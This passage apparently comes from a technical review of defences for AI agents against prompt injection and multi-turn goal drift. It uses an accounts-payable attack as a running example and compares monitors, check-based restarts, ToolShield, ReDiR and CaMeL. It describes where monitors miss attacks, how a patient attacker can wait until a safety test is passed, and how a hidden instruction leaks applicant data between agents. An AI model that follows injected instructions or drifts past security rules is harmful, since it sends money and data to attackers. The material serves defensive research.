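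Simple checks worked better than the monitor in one comparison. The first check recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the tool results. It caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Adding a second check, that the agent had made every required tool call, raised the catch rate to 96%. On 120 new runs, the combined checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms.

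These failures were ordinary mistakes, not attacks, but the check for required calls would also suit the accounts-payable agent. The check needs no risk score, and it would stop the attack on turn 5 because the call-back was missing, however convincing the treasury procedure sounded.

Dubey also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a second monitor. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of corrupted-context cases, while the first monitor caught all the corrupted-context cases in the same dataset. If the second monitor reads only sessions the first has flagged, it can't catch the drift that the first misses. An operator could avoid this by also sending it a random sample of unflagged sessions and every session that involves a payment.

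### Attackers who wait

An attacker can also behave normally until a safety test is over. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates the harm this allows when a system passes a test once and then runs without further checks. For an attacker who starts right after the pass, the expected number of harmful events is:

$$J_n = v \times \mathbb{E}[\max(0,\; n - S_0)]$$

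Here $n$ is the total number of tasks, $S_0$ is the task on which an unattacked system passes the test, and $v$ is the chance of harm per task once the attack starts. If the system passes on task 10 of 40 and $v$ is 0.5, the expected number of harmful tasks is 15. A stricter test may delay the pass, but it can't distinguish an inactive attacker from no attacker.

In a simulated banking test, all 48 runs passed. Singh then continued each run twice with the same four tasks, once with an attack and once without. The agent broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack and in none of the 191 completed tasks without it.

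Singh also tested a monitor that keeps checking and permanently stops the agent after an alarm. It uses a betting test that spreads its bets over many possible attack rates. Although the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current value, violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack.

The agent also completed fewer tasks, 12.21 on average instead of 24. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would produce about 6.1 violations, so the shorter runs explain most but not all of the reduction. The monitor relies only on violations that have already happened. If the violations were wrong payments, almost four before a stop would be unacceptable, so an operator would still need a check before each payment.

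The same reasoning applies to trust a user has earned. If an accounts-payable operator stopped monitoring users after a year of normal requests, a patient attacker or someone who stole a trusted clerk's account could act unmonitored.

### Reminders and safety advice

The operator can use several thresholds instead of one. In the cumulative-sum example, a sum above 0.1 could trigger a reminder on turn 3, a sum above 0.3 could suspend payments on turn 4, and a sum above 0.7 could halt the session on turn 5. A false alarm at the lowest threshold would then do little harm, because it would only trigger a reminder.

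A reminder needs only a few extra tokens, but the agent can ignore it. *Drift No More?* found that reminders reduced drift only modestly. Many attacks also still succeeded after DART's reminder.

ToolShield gives the agent more specific advice, and gives it from the start instead of after an alarm. Li, Yu and colleagues designed it to prepare the advice in four stages:

1. The agent reads a new tool's documentation and writes test cases for harmful uses, including ones that combine several tools.
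2. It runs these cases in an isolated environment.
3. It summarises what happened and turns the result into safety advice.
4. It adds the advice to a list, revises an existing entry or skips advice the list already covers.

On MT-AgentRisk, the finished list reduced attack success by about 30 percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved most, with attack success falling from 72% to 22%. It refused none of 170 harmless tasks, and its success rate on them only fell from 95.3% to 94.1%. Each piece of advice cost \$0.16 to \$1.06 to produce, depending on the model, and models could use advice written by another model.

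Running the test cases seems to matter, since both a description of the attack types and advice the agent wrote from the documentation alone helped less. Wang and colleagues suggest that DART's reminder did better than ToolShield's advice because it comes when drift appears and identifies the text that contributed to the drift.

An attacker who adapts can still succeed despite the advice. When Li, He and colleagues tested ToolShield against STAC, attacks succeeded 68.5% of the time on the attacker's first request and 78.1% by the third. They conclude that no defence based only on prompts is sufficient. In the accounts-payable case, advice to be careful with bank details might lead the agent to look for the relevant rule and find the false exception.

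### Restoring the task and removing text

A stronger response is to return the agent to an earlier point. The harness can reload the operator's rules and the original task, keep facts it can verify, and discard the rest of the conversation. The user may have to repeat legitimate requests, and the agent loses some of its work.

Dubey tested this on 55 runs that had given wrong answers. The harness returned each agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue. Simply trying again recovered 16%. Telling the agent which check it had failed recovered 45%, and the method broke no correct runs because the checks hadn't flagged any. These agents had made ordinary mistakes, whereas an attacker can repeat the false claim after the restart.

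The restart also has to go back far enough to remove the agent's agreement to the exception. Returning to turn 4 would leave that agreement in the agent's context. Returning to turn 1 would remove it, but the harness would also have to delete the saved note, or the agent might retrieve the note on turn 5. Restarting the conversation doesn't reverse changes to other systems either.

If the monitor can identify the misleading text, the harness can remove only that part. AgentSentry removes misleading instructions from tool results in this way. *S³* (Xiao, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses a separate guard agent to check the main agent's inputs, memories, plans and tool use at each stage. The guard removes injected text from a tool result before the main agent reads it, so the task can continue.

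Removing text requires an extra check and can delete information the agent needs. It fails when the monitor picks the wrong segment, when a copy remains elsewhere in the context, or when individually harmless requests combine to cause harm. If the harm has already happened, Xiao and colleagues' guard agent carries out prepared steps to contain it. For a wrong payment, these might include asking the bank to recall the money and restoring the supplier's old details.

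### Approval, reduced permissions and halting

Human approval can stop an action even when the agent judges it to be correct. But seeking approval delays the work and uses staff time. People also become less careful as requests accumulate, which happened with Anthropic's testers.

The approval request should go to someone other than the user, as with confirming a memory about payment rules. The approver should see, from the harness's records, the old and new account numbers, where the new one came from, and that no call-back was made. If they see only the agent's explanation, they may accept the treasury procedure, as the agent did.

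After an alarm, the harness can also remove some of the agent's permissions. The accounts-payable agent could still answer questions about invoices but not save notes, change bank details or make payments. Xie similarly lists suspending a specific feature as a possible response. Users with legitimate payments would have to wait, but other work could continue. Removing permissions fails if the remaining ones are enough to cause harm. For example, an agent that can still search mailboxes can collect confidential data.

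Halting the session is the strictest response, but it also ends legitimate work, and a badly timed halt can leave a task half-finished. If the harness stops the agent after the agent changes the supplier's account number but before it pays, the wrong number remains in the system, and another agent could send the next payment to that account. The harness therefore needs to undo the change or mark the supplier's record as blocked.

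Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, train an agent to halt itself. Their method, ReDiR, uses the fact that a model may recognise a harmful task in a single prompt but miss it when the task is spread over several turns:

1. The researchers run an attack over several turns and stop just before the agent's response to the last request.
2. They give the same model the whole harmful task in one prompt and keep a response that safely ends the task.
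3. They train an encoder to convert the original conversation into eight vectors that lead the model to give that safe response.
4. During use, the encoder creates new vectors before every action, and the harness adds them to the model's input.

Dai and colleagues tested ReDiR on three models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. It reduced the attack success rate on MT-AgentRisk from 48.2–65.8% to 0.0–7.9%. The rate stayed below 7% on eight groups of tools left out of training. This is better evidence than a lower refusal threshold would provide, because they checked whether the agent completed the harmful task. They counted a stop as safe only if the agent ended the task before the harm, which happened in 82.7% to 98.6% of attacks.

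In the same tests, 31.5% to 54.7% of attacks still succeeded against ToolShield. ToolShield normally explores each new tool, but here all the defences could learn only from 55 file-system tasks. An operator who uses it as intended should therefore expect fewer attacks to succeed.

ReDiR was less effective against indirect prompt injection. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 20.7% to 13.1% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 17.1% to 11.8% for Ministral 3 8B. MAGE, a defence that keeps a separate memory of safety-relevant events, reduced both rates to about 1%, but the agents then completed fewer legitimate tasks.

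ReDiR needs access to the model's internals, and it can only recover warnings that the model would detect in a single prompt. A request to change a supplier's bank details and pay an invoice is ordinary, so the accounts-payable agent would also need the call-back rule in its instructions. If the attacker spread the task over separate sessions, the encoder would not receive the earlier steps.

### A lower threshold for irreversible actions

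The right threshold depends on how much an action could cost. If a hold always prevents the loss, it is worthwhile when:

$$p \times L > C$$

Holding an action makes sense when $pL > C$, where $p$ is the probability that the action is harmful, $L$ is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and $C$ is the cost of the hold. Suppose a wrong payment would lose \$50,000 and a hold costs \$20 in staff time. The payment is then worth holding if the probability of harm is above 0.04%. For an action that would cost only \$100 to reverse, the probability would have to exceed 20%.

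Fewer than 1% of the monitor's alarms in the first example were real. But if every alarm involved a \$50,000 payment, checking all 1,209 would cost about \$24,000 and could prevent \$500,000 in losses, assuming reviewers caught all 10 attacks. Reviewers who find only one attack per 120 alarms may start approving payments without checking them carefully, which would reduce the benefit.

The operator can therefore keep a high threshold for invoice lookups and use a low one for payments. Suppose the attacker adds three harmless questions before turn 5, so the cumulative sum reaches only 0.35. A general threshold of 0.7 would miss the attack, but a payment threshold of 0.3 would hold the payment.

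A hold right before the action also helps against attacks that become visible only at the last step, like those in STAC. The harness should apply the same low threshold to earlier steps that make a later payment dangerous, such as changing an account number.

### Rules about what may authorise an action

An operator can also limit harmful actions without detecting drift. If only a completed call-back can authorise new bank details, it doesn't matter how gradually or convincingly someone argues for an exception in chat.

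CaMeL, a design from 2025, applies this idea to prompt injection. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the system separates planning from reading untrusted material:

1. A planning model reads the user's trusted request and writes a short program for the task. It doesn't see the content of emails or other tool results.
2. A program called an interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information such as an invoice amount from untrusted text.
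4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted uses, and checks these labels before tool calls.

An instruction hidden in an email can change a value, such as the invoice amount, but can't add an action to the plan. The operator can then write rules about values, such as requiring a new account number to come from a call-back record, not an email.

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) demonstrates this with three agents that each use CaMeL. A user asks the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent reads the applicant database, which contains a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent puts the resulting summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the whole request as trusted, so it also follows the hidden instruction and emails the applicants'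 data to an outsider.

Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects an instruction to another agent if any part of it depends on a tool result. Data keeps its source labels when it passes between agents.

The researchers tested five models on 949 attack cases each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show whether CaMeL would protect it from stronger attacks.

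The separation makes some tasks harder, because the planning model has to decide how to handle a document it hasn't seen. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues also had to add descriptions of what each tool returns so the planning model could write a working program.

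Untrusted data can still affect which of the plan's actions are carried out. If the plan is to update a supplier's account number whenever an email announces a change, a false email can trigger the update. A rule restricting where the account number can come from could stop this, but the researchers ran their tests without such rules. Their results show that CaMeL keeps attackers from adding actions, but not how well it protects the values used in permitted actions.

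CaMeL would not stop the accounts-payable attack by default, because it treats the user's request as trusted and the attacker is the user. The operator would have to give different people different powers. A clerk could ask for a payment, but a new account would need a call-back record, and only the head of treasury could approve an exception. The payment system should enforce these rules outside the model, so the agent can't waive them.

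Such rules work only for dangers that the operator has anticipated, and any procedure for emergencies gives attackers another target. They also can't identify harmful uses of legitimate authority. In the STAC example, a rule about who may delete archives would not protect the only copy of the document. The operator still needs a monitor that connects the deletion request with the earlier steps, or a backup that makes the deletion reversible.
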